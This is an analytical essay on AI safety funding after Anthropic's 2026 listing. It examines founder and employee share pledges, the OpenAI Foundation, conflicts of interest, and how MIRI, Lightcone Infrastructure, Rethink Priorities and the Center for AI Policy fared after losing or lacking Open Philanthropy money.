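Jaan Tallinn could have replaced only a small part of what Good Ventures gives, but the people and foundations who own AI companies could, on paper, replace all of it many times over. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If they paid that out evenly over 20 years and a tenth went to AI safety, the field would get $560 million a year, about as much as all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025.

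Most of this wealth is still in shares, though, and most of the shares became valuable only after today's AI safety groups had opened.

### Pledges, shares and grants

The founders' pledge is nonbinding, and they have not said when they will give the money or who will receive it, according to Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026). The pledge's value also depends on the share price. In *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026), Transformer, a news site that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, valued the pledge at $37.8 billion. At the offer price eight months later, it was worth three times as much.

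Anthropic's founders can give away most of their stock without losing their majority vote on most matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that majority, 50.1%, comes from a single special share with no economic value, and they can keep it while giving away all their other stock. They therefore lack a common reason for founders to hold on to shares, which is to keep control of their company.

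Employees' gifts are firmer than the founders' pledge, because Anthropic matches donated equity with non-voting shares of its own. Early employees could pledge up to half of their equity, and the company would add three shares for each one they gave. People who joined from 2025 on reportedly get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of their equity. An early employee with $1 million in shares could send $2 million to charity, $500,000 of it her own, while a later colleague with the same holding could send $500,000 in total.

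That difference favors AI safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. The people with the most generous match are therefore also the most likely to care about the field. The sums are large enough to appear in the company's accounts. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense connected with this giving.

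Even a completed gift of shares may not have reached a working charity or paid any researcher's salary. Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held by a charity. The donor can't take the money back, but she can wait years before recommending a grant.

Anthropic also plans to give as a company. It has committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the offer valuation, and the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, and Anthropic's main example is helping workers displaced by AI. The fund may do little for outside safety groups, since Anthropic says it keeps its own safety research inside the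 company.

The OpenAI Foundation has had access to its wealth for longer. It owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), a local site about AI. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and reducing the risks of AI, but when it announced its first grants it had not said how fast it would spend the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion within a year.

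The OpenAI Foundation's first grants had little to do with AI safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 community organizations in December 2025 and a further $9.5 million later. By July 2026 the foundation had announced about $130 million in grants across all its areas. AI model safety is one of four subjects in its AI resilience program, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on young people.

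| Holder | Value on paper | What it has promised | What holders have sold or granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $140 billion at the offer price | 80%, with no dates | No total announced |
| Anthropic's employees | No total announced | Individual pledges, which the company matches | Up to $6 billion in shares on offer in February 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the offer price | 5% of the company's shares | No grants announced |
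| OpenAI Foundation | About $220 billion | $25 billion, of which $1 billion by March 2027 | About $130 million in grants by July 2026 |

Some of the new money may already be arriving through donor advisers. Longview Philanthropy directed over twice as much in 2025 as in 2024. Its published running total then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, an increase of about $177 million in six months. Macroscopic, formerly called Polaris Ventures, planned to more than triple its giving in 2026. The timing of Longview's increase is consistent with money from the employees' share sale, but Longview advises many kinds of wealthy people and may have found its new donors elsewhere.

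### What money existed when the groups began

Redwood Research opened in 2021, the same year that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Anthropic's shareholders had not yet made any money from their shares, so Redwood's founders could not have asked them for it. The table compares the starting dates of some well-known groups with the dates when each source of money became available.

| When | AI safety groups that began | Money that donors could newly spend |
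|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | – |
| 2011 | – | Good Ventures |
| 2014 | – | Proceeds from Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind |
| 2019 | – | SFF, with Tallinn's money |
| 2021 | Redwood Research, MATS (out of an older student initiative) | – |
| 2022 | FAR.AI, Epoch AI, Center for AI Safety | The FTX founders' money, until November |
| October 2025 | – | The OpenAI Foundation's stake |
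| February 2026 | – | Up to $6 billion of Anthropic employees' shares |
| November 2026 | – | Shares that existing holders sold in Anthropic's offering |
| Spring 2027 | – | Most of the remaining employees' shares |

Wealth from AI companies is mostly new, but DeepMind is a partial exception. Tallinn invested in it early, so some of his later donations may have come from an AI company. But that money already belonged to a donor who funded AI safety, and the previous section counted it.

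OpenAI's nonprofit has existed since 2015, but Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, dates its access to significant resources to the company's recapitalization in the fall of 2025, which restructured its ownership. A group that needed a first grant in 2017 would have found that the nonprofit was an AI lab raising donations itself.

People at Anthropic were held back less by a lack of wealth than by being unable to sell their shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion just over a year later. At the earlier valuation, the shares the founders have pledged would have been worth about $4.6 billion, or eight times what Manifund's listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025. But the company was private, so an employee who wanted to support a group in spring 2025 usually had no buyer for her stock.

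Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written when Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion, tried to get around this. In its example, Alice, an employee, wants to give $100,000 to MATS. She contributes $25,000 of stock, and Anthropic's match brings the total to $100,000. Dave, an outside donor with cash, pays MATS now and takes over the financial interest in the shares. He will donate the proceeds after a future sale. MATS gets the money at once only because Dave already had cash set aside for charity. The swap makes a gift arrive sooner but creates no new cash, so it could have funded the field's early years only if there had been enough donors like Dave at the time.

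A group that would not have been founded without a donor could therefore survive without that donor today. Anthropic's listing doesn't weaken the claim that Redwood owed its founding to Open Philanthropy, because the relevant alternatives are the donors of 2021. But it may weaken the claim that Redwood would close without Coefficient Giving now. That claim could be true in 2024 and false in 2028 even if neither Redwood nor Coefficient Giving changed.

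December 2026 is too early to call it false. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to Pollard. Transformer reported that buyers in the February sale had trouble finding employees willing to sell, partly because staff expected the company to be worth more later. Its value did rise, at least until the listing. A donor who expects her shares to multiply in value has a good reason to delay, even if she intends to give.

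Suppose a lab needs $150,000 a month to stay open and gets $50,000 a month from small donors. Its dominant funder stops paying at the end of December 2026. An Anthropic employee is willing to take over, but she can't sell her shares until May and then needs until September to choose her grants. The lab has to find $100,000 a month for eight months, or $800,000. If it has $500,000 in reserve, the money runs out at the end of May, and its researchers have other jobs by the time she is ready to fund it.

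Other donors can shorten such a gap if they expect it. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project at SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if Anthropic's employees were about to give a lot, money donated before they did would be worth more. He was considering giving from his savings. A small donor who follows this reasoning might keep a group running for eight months and so make a much larger donor's gift possible.

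Rich people often take longer than eight months to start giving. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many give modestly or not at all early on because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Mowshowitz also expects new donors to delay, and then to prefer safe choices that are easy to understand. If he is right, Coefficient Giving's best-known grantees have a fair chance of finding new support within a few years, while an unconventional two-person project might still depend on its current funder.

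### Is the new money separate from the old?

Moskovitz, the dominant donor, and Tallinn, the most obvious alternative, both own or have owned part of Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (whose foundation is Schmidt Sciences) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also took part. The funders that these investors back, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for about 77% of the AI safety money that Manifund expects in 2026.

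Far less than 77% of the money was made through AI labs, because Moskovitz became rich through Facebook and Schmidt through Google. But because of the overlap, Austin Chen's worry about a crash in AI shares applies well beyond Moskovitz and Tallinn. A crash would also shrink the new fortunes that were supposed to replace theirs.

Moskovitz has distanced himself from his investment in Anthropic. In the New York Times report that Matrice Jacobine relayed, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that the company and its competitors should slow down. He had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

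If that nonprofit supports the same groups as Good Ventures, Anthropic's success will increase the donor's dominance. Grantees would have a richer supporter but no alternative to him. If the nonprofit has its own staff and priorities, it could act as a partly independent funder, though its money would still come from the same couple.

In 2023, Tallinn told the news site Semafor that his attempt to make AI safer by investing in AI companies had failed. He welcomed Anthropic's focus on safety but said the company also added to the spread of AI.

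Moskovitz's funding may also have helped create some of the new donors. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Open Philanthropy was for years the main funder of the organization that runs these conferences. An employee who first heard about AI risk at one of them might not be a potential donor if Moskovitz had spent his fortune on something else.

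There is evidence against this for at least two of Anthropic's founders. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, got to know each other as doctoral students on a car ride to a fellowship event. In a talk that Pollard quotes, Kaplan recalls that they spent the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. That was years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants. Three leading figures at the company, including Amodei, have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income. Giving What We Can is also older than Open Philanthropy.

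Whether these donors count as substitutes depends on whether we imagine Good Ventures leaving now or never having entered the field. Suppose Anthropic's employees would give $400 million a year to AI safety, and half of it comes from people who learned of the cause through groups that Good Ventures funded. All $400 million would still be available to its grantees if Good Ventures left tomorrow, but only $200 million would be if it had never entered the field. So a critic who says that the new donors exist because of Moskovitz may be partly right about the field's history, but this doesn't matter to a lab deciding whether it can survive without him.

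A donor's current advisers matter more to such a lab than where she first heard of the cause. Coefficient Giving invites outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Longview and Astralis offer similar help. An employee with new money and little free time may well accept. Her money would then go to groups that Coefficient Giving already likes, not to one it had just dropped. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" as more money arrived, but its role depends partly on how many new donors ask it where to give.

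### Would they pay for groups that oppose the companies?

Some AI safety groups help AI companies with research or training. Others audit the companies, campaign for laws that would restrict them, or want them to stop. A person whose fortune is in Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer the groups that help.

Giving the shares away doesn't entirely remove that reason. Suppose a law would slow Anthropic down and cut its share price by 10%. At the offer price, the founders' pledge would lose $11.2 billion of its value, leaving that much less for the causes they care about. Someone who sincerely wants to cure diseases or prevent pandemics could therefore oppose the law for charitable reasons. The OpenAI Foundation is in the same position, since most of its wealth is in shares of the company it is supposed to oversee.

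Critics expect this to affect where the money goes. Transformer quotes an effective altruism forum user who predicted that donors from the industry would be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer itself thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would get little from sales of Anthropic stock. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. But there are many possible reasons for a refusal, and Coefficient Giving turns down most of the proposals it sees.

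Relations have worsened since then. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, demanding a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI on its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Current employees presumably disagree, but they would have to fund people who believe this about their employer.

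Tallinn is the best counterexample. While he held a stake in Anthropic, he funded groups that want AI development slowed or stopped. In 2025 he offered MIRI, whose leaders call for an international halt, $1.6 million in matching funds through SFF. He also backed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strict regulation. His published priorities for SFF include speed limits for AI, liability laws, committees that could veto projects, and off-switches. Moskovitz is another counterexample, since he funded PauseAI Global through SFF's 2026 round.

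These two cases show that a donor can own Anthropic shares and still fund the company's opponents. They are weaker evidence about whether employees would do the same, because Tallinn was rich and worried about AI long before Anthropic existed, and neither man depends on the company for his salary, colleagues or daily work.

The employees have a short record of giving. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener, according to Transformer's tally of campaign filings. Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety regulation. So both the company and its staff are willing to fund support for laws that would bind Anthropic, at least if the company finds those laws acceptable. They would probably be much less willing to fund a campaign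 to shut down its main research program.

Former employees may be more willing. They could also sell shares in February 2026, and some have broken with the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September over safety, spoke at the protest on the day of the listing. A few people with large holdings who leave for the same reason could fund the whole movement for a pause, which has so far run on very small budgets.

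Companies also pay outsiders they do not control, though usually for less threatening work. In August 2026 OpenAI funded projects on the economic and social impact of AI at think tanks from across the political spectrum, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That would exclude much of what the advocacy groups do, even if the fund's managers approved of them.

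Some groups would refuse the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models are dangerous, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It added that its practice is generally much stricter and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

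Anthropic's own rules create a similar problem. The February 2026 version of its safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. A nonprofit that replaced Coefficient Giving's money with donations from those employees might stay open but lose its standing as an independent reviewer. An auditor that puts its independence first therefore can't accept much of the new wealth, and losing an existing funder could be almost as dangerous for it as before Anthropic's listing.

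## What happened to AI safety groups that lost Open Philanthropy's money?

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas of work, and a few groups had to find out whether anyone else would fund them. It said that these areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area, and that it had already told the affected grantees. It took responsibility for the decision rather than attributing it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

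The lost funding was small enough for other donors to replace. The exits removed less than $30 million across all causes from the roughly $600 million a year that Good Ventures was giving. If the 10% limit applies to the $168 million that Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, AI safety groups lost less than $17 million a year, while SFF was giving $41 million. Still, a single group could lose half its income, even though the total cut was a small share of Good Ventures' giving.

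### What Good Ventures cut, and why

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it excluded. Alexander Berger named one, research on digital minds, which concerns whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring it as a new area. Other people who knew of the cuts also named work on wild animals and on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. The exclusion that mattered most for AI safety groups was "rationality community building", meaning support for the community around LessWrong. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Good Ventures would not fund such work even if it mainly helped AI safety researchers outside that community.

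Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had also said it was not the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy on AI policy, though the boundaries were fuzzy. Oliver Habryka claimed much more broadly that Open Philanthropy avoided nearly everyone right of center. He had a language model review its 2024 grants and concluded that there were no American counterexamples. Others pointed to earlier grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and to a project of the American Conservative Union. Those grants paid for work on immigration and criminal justice, so they don't show what Good Ventures would have accepted in AI policy.

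Good Ventures' official explanation was that its leaders' attention was limited. It had added many new areas in a couple of years, each of which took up their time, and it wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. In the online discussion that followed, Moskovitz added that he felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and that he thought energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money.

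Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where he said many people disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin, and his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years. A public clarification had barely helped. He had once suggested giving an endowment to an independent grantmaker so that its choices would no longer be his responsibility, but his advisers told him critics would blame him anyway.

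Moskovitz said that he first tried to deal with grants individually. This failed because he could not tell from a proposal which grants he would later regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the decisions to its staff. He therefore ruled out whole areas and accepted that he would miss some good opportunities.

Some critics thought "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz disliked the work or feared for his reputation. Habryka argued that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions rather than really shortening its list of priorities, since Lightcone worked on AI safety, which was still a priority. Moskovitz agreed that he had used broad strokes but said that "PR risk" described his reasons too narrowly. Another participant pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism was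 about work that Good Ventures would keep funding. If so, the cuts were a poor way to avoid bad press, although Moskovitz may have been more worried about future controversies.

Good Ventures' reason for leaving affects the groups' chances of finding another donor. If it left because the work was a burden to a famous couple, a less prominent donor could take over with little difficulty. If it left because it doubted the work, other donors might have the same doubts. Moskovitz said he thought nearly all of the work was valuable in expectation and hoped others would fund it. But he said he would not explain specific decisions, because any detail he gave would start another argument. Other donors therefore had trouble finding out which groups needed them.

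Berger apologized to the grantees for the surprise. One participant argued that a dominant funder should give more notice than an ordinary one, just as an employer should before a mass layoff. Groups that lose the same funder compete for the same few donors, much as workers laid off together compete for the same few openings.

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now willing to fund work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider more right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change, because it was already finding other donors for such work. The exit from these areas had lasted little more than a year, so a group with 18 months of reserves could have waited it out if it had known the exit would end. The announcement did not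 mention rationality community building, and in late 2025 Lightcone still believed it was on a blacklist.

### Three groups compared

The table covers two organizations and one program within an organization. MIRI's grants ended well before 2024, so it is a separate case from the exits.

| Group | Share of budget from Open Philanthropy | Notice | Who replaced the money | What shrank or ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
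| MIRI | A third to a half in 2019, and perhaps half in 2020 | Not known; last large grant in 2020 | Large gifts in 2020 and 2021; later SFF, about 350 donors and Moskovitz himself | Spending fell 30% by 2022, probably by choice |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About half, going by its 2023 grant | Exit grant for part of its work in 2023; no new grants from 2024 | Two cryptocurrency billionaires, SFF, individual donors and event income; Moskovitz in 2026 | Lightspeed Grants |
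| Rethink Priorities' work on digital minds | Not public | Good Ventures told grantees before its 2024 announcement | Some short-term funding | Long-term funding for the program |

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI opened in 2000, long before Good Ventures existed, so its founding did not depend on Moskovitz's money. But Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2016 and became a major supporter. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists three large grants: $3.75 million over three years from October 2017, $2.65 million over two years from February 2019, and $7.70 million in 2020.

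The first two grants overlapped in 2019 and together averaged about $2.6 million a year. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 (MIRI, 2025), so these grants covered between a third and a half of its 2019 spending. The 2020 grant alone equaled MIRI's spending that year, which was its highest of the period. If MIRI was supposed to use the grant over two years, like the 2019 grant, it covered about half of that year's spending.

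It is less clear why the grants ended. The 2024 exits came too late to be the original reason. MIRI may not have needed more money, because donors gave it so much in 2020 and 2021 that it held no fundraiser for six years. Around 2022, it also shifted from mainly technical research to warning the public and politicians about AI. A funder that had paid for research could reasonably have lost interest as MIRI gave most of it up.

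MIRI's accounts show that it relied mostly on other money after that. It spent at least $28.7 million from 2021 to 2025 and expected to have $10 million left at the end of 2025. Even if it had saved all of Open Philanthropy's last grant for those years, the grant would have covered only about a quarter of the spending, so the rest must have come from other donors and savings. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) mentions that donors with ties to cryptocurrency have given it a lot in boom years, and 2021 was such a year.

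These donors gave in 2020 and 2021, just after Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, so they were probably not responding to its departure. MIRI was fortunate that the money arrived beforehand and was enough to last for years. If they had waited until MIRI was short of money, the cryptocurrency crash of 2022 might have left them with much less to give.

MIRI's spending fell by 30% between 2020 and 2022, after it scaled back its work. But it had enough savings to keep operating for years without a fundraiser, so a change of plans explains the drop better than a lack of money does. By 2025 its spending was back up to about $7.1 million.

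In December 2025, MIRI tried to raise $6 million. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years of spending in reserve. SFF's one-to-one matching pledge could supply $1.6 million of the $6 million.

About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, so MIRI received the full match and raised $3.4 million in total. The match seems to have helped. By December 24, donors had given only $515,000, less than a third of what MIRI needed to receive all of the matching money. They gave most of the rest in the final week, including $582,000 on the last day. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the amount required, and checks and other late payments brought the total to $1.8 million.

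This was the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history, but it covered less than half of a year's planned spending. At that rate, small donors and SFF could not have kept MIRI at its current size on their own. Without new gifts, MIRI's $10 million reserve would have lasted about 15 months at the planned level of spending, or 22 months at the 2022 level.

In January 2026, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Moskovitz then gave $10 million. MIRI credits the gift to him personally and does not mention Coefficient Giving. His gift made up 61% of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in the fundraiser and the weeks after it. Judging by that income alone, MIRI might seem to have depended on him.

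MIRI had already reached its target before Moskovitz's gift. Its $10 million in reserves, the $3.4 million from the fundraiser and the anonymous gift add up to $16.3 million, slightly more than two years of planned spending. Moskovitz's gift paid for about 15 more months, or for faster growth. MIRI says the new money will let it hire with much more confidence. So MIRI did not need his gift to survive the next two years, but the gift did affect its scale and long-term security.

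### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone had much less in reserve. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.5 million in 2022 and $2.96 million over two years in 2023. The 2023 grant consisted of $2.59 million for LessWrong and for exploring new projects, and a $370,000 exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work. Lightcone therefore lost Open Philanthropy's funding in two stages, first for everything except LessWrong and then, in 2024, for LessWrong too.

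Lightcone's 2023 grant averaged about $1.5 million a year, half of what was then its $3 million annual budget. It had previously been spending $8 million a year. Part of the drop in spending may be due to the end of building work on Lighthaven, its Berkeley campus for conferences and research programs. Lightcone had bought a hotel property there for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million converting it into the campus.

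Lightcone Infrastructure lost other funding besides Open Philanthropy's. Its three main sources of money in 2022 were Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, which ended when FTX collapsed. Tallinn and SFF's parent organization had helped Lightcone pay $1.7 million to settle a claim by FTX's bankruptcy estate, and Tallinn was withholding half of any later SFF grants toward the resulting debt until the withheld money totaled $1.29 million. Treating the three sources as roughly equal, Lightcone estimated that it had kept only a sixth of its funding. By the same rough estimate, it would have kept half if Open Philanthropy had stayed.

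SFF was a weaker alternative funder for Lightcone than its total giving suggests. About half of SFF's evaluators have usually been unable to recommend money for Lightcone because they are friends with its staff and SFF has strict conflict-of-interest rules. In a small field, a group's connections can make it harder for the most likely replacement funder to support it.

Individual donors replaced much of the lost money. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, and the writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone then held a public fundraiser in late 2024, when it had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending. It sought $3 million for the next year, partly to cover two annual interest payments of $1 million each on the campus, including one it had postponed.

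That fundraiser brought in just over $2 million. In mid-2025, SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, gave Lightcone enough to make the postponed payment. Otherwise, Lightcone would have needed an expensive loan against a neighboring building.

A year later, Lightcone Infrastructure again had less than a month of money left. Habryka wrote that it would probably shut down if it could not raise about $1.4 million, and that it needed $2 million to continue as before. He hoped for $3 million. Its fundraising page shows $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, an average of about $21,000. That is only about 4% above the minimum Habryka had given, though any gifts made in other ways would add to the total.

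Lightcone also survived by earning money. In 2025, Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million from events and cost about $3.6 million to run, including interest, so it needed only $400,000 in donations. MATS, which Coefficient Giving funds, paid about $1.2 million of that income, so some Good Ventures money may still have reached Lightcone as rent. MATS was about to move to its own building.

Lightcone's staff also helped fund it by accepting lower salaries. Its policy is to pay people about 70% of what they could earn in industry, and by late 2025 it had not raised salaries for quite a while. An employee who could earn $300,000 elsewhere and accepts $210,000 is in effect giving Lightcone $90,000 a year. This contribution doesn't appear in any list of donors, and it can stop as soon as the employee takes another job.

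The clearest loss was Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka gave up largely because Open Philanthropy would not fund it. It was still running when Lightcone Infrastructure listed it in an earlier appeal. In 2025, Lightcone again lacked the money to do as much work on grantmaking tools as it wanted. LessWrong survived, and its traffic rose that year. The loss of funding meant that the field waited about three more years for a way to bring in new donors, until Lightcone Commons opened in 2026.

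We don't know whether Open Philanthropy would have kept funding Lightcone if Good Ventures had allowed it. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, thought LessWrong had been very good for AI safety. But he wrote that Good Ventures exited before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew its support, or at what level, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided. He also suspected that extra money did less good at LessWrong than at many other grantees, since users write most of what appears there. The exit may therefore have cost Lightcone less than $1.5 million a year.

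Moskovitz later returned as a donor to Lightcone as well. He had written in 2024 that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community. Lightcone went about two years without a new grant from him and nearly ran out of money in both. His $3.0 million through SFF's 2026 round was more than the $2 million Lightcone had said it needed for the year.

### Rethink Priorities' work on digital minds

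Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies animal welfare and digital minds, survived the 2024 exits, but some of its programs lost their main source of money. A few months after the announcement, one person who described its finances thought its work on digital minds had lost significant funding, but called this estimate speculative. It had raised some other money for the program but had no long-term funding commitments.

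Open Philanthropy was still only considering funding work on digital minds, so part of this loss may have been grants that Rethink Priorities expected and never received. Such a loss is hard to measure. If a group expected $500,000 a year and received nothing, it might have to cancel plans to hire researchers, but its accounts would not show a drop in income.

Its research on insects did better because another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support it through 2026. Both programs lost the same funder at about the same time and belonged to the same organization, so the quality of its management or fundraising can't easily explain the difference. A foundation already cared about insects, but apparently no donor was ready to make a similar commitment to digital minds in 2024.

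That changed within about a year. By the end of 2025, Longview Philanthropy was offering a Digital Sentience Fund to donors who give more than $100,000, and Good Ventures had said it would consider funding such work again.

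## What happened to groups that Open Philanthropy refused?

MIRI and Lightcone had years of support from Open Philanthropy before they had to manage without it. The Center for AI Policy and Arkose apparently never had any. Both started on other donors' money and closed in 2025 when that money ran out and none of the larger funders would replace it.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for binding rules on the most advanced AI systems. Its model bill would have required private audits of these systems and let a new government office block their release. CAIP opened in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. At launch, it said its first money had come from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It later described its supporters as mainly individuals, several of whom had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge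 funds. SFF added $288,000 in its 2024 round.

CAIP raised money easily at first. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote that in 2024 several donors gave six-figure sums after a single half-hour video call. He needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee but about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year. He hired people as quickly as he could find them, and CAIP reached its full staff of ten in January 2025.

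CAIP's income then fell by more than half. By May 2025, it needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, and had $150,000 left. Green-Lowe had sought funding from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang, but all eight had turned him down.

Green-Lowe still hoped for money from five sources, but most of it would have come too late. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would not announce its grants until June, and SFF would probably not pay until September or October. One private donor's pledge was held up by delays at the US tax agency. CAIP had enough cash to last only until the end of May, and it needed about $530,000 from somebody else to keep going until a payment at the beginning of October. Even if all five sources had given generously,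 the money would barely have covered the year. CAIP had stopped operating by the end of June.

Green-Lowe had considered cutting staff but decided against it. CAIP had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and he thought they could not do their jobs without researchers, organizers and a communications director. CAIP had managed with five or fewer employees for most of its first year, though he felt working without some of these roles had hurt it politically. Halving the staff in May 2025 would have made the remaining $150,000 last a little over two months instead of about one. CAIP would have been much safer if it had never grown past five people, so the ease of raising money in 2024 probably contributed to its crisis in 2025.

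### Why the funders said no

According to Green-Lowe, none of the eight could give him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some thought other groups were more promising, some no longer saw politics as an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money.

In its rejection letter, which he later published, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but expressed doubts about its political skills. It called CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still not strong enough. It also said that it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4)s like CAIP, which are American nonprofits that can lobby much more freely than charities. Donors can't deduct gifts to such groups from their taxes, and many foundations can't fund them. Open Philanthropy explained that money for these groups was therefore scarce, and that several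 others were doing great work without enough donors to fund them all.

Few other donors will pay for lobbying, so a lobbying group that Open Philanthropy turns down is more likely to close. But the shortage of donors also means that Open Philanthropy has other good uses for the money, so CAIP could have been the wrong group to fund even if its survival depended entirely on Open Philanthropy's decision.

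A former research fellow at CAIP, who wrote a long account of its closure, estimated that only about 2.5% of AI safety money, or roughly $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy. He was very unsure of this and thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. On his central estimate, CAIP's budget would have taken 8% of the money available for direct advocacy. A research lab of the same size would have needed a far smaller share of donations for research.

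He began writing believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but came to think that few of them ruled it out and that many set standards hardly any group could meet. Funders worried that a clumsy group could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal. They also worried that a weaker group would take up time that congressional staff could have given to a better one. He thought the first concern justified a higher standard, though perhaps not one as high as funders had set. He was less convinced by the second, because a meeting about AI can make a politician more willing to attend another.

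Open Philanthropy's other grants support his revised view, because they show that it was willing to pay for advocacy, though not for CAIP's. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* relays that Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that lobbies in Washington, had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its lobbying and its charitable work. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, enough to fund CAIP for almost a year and a half.

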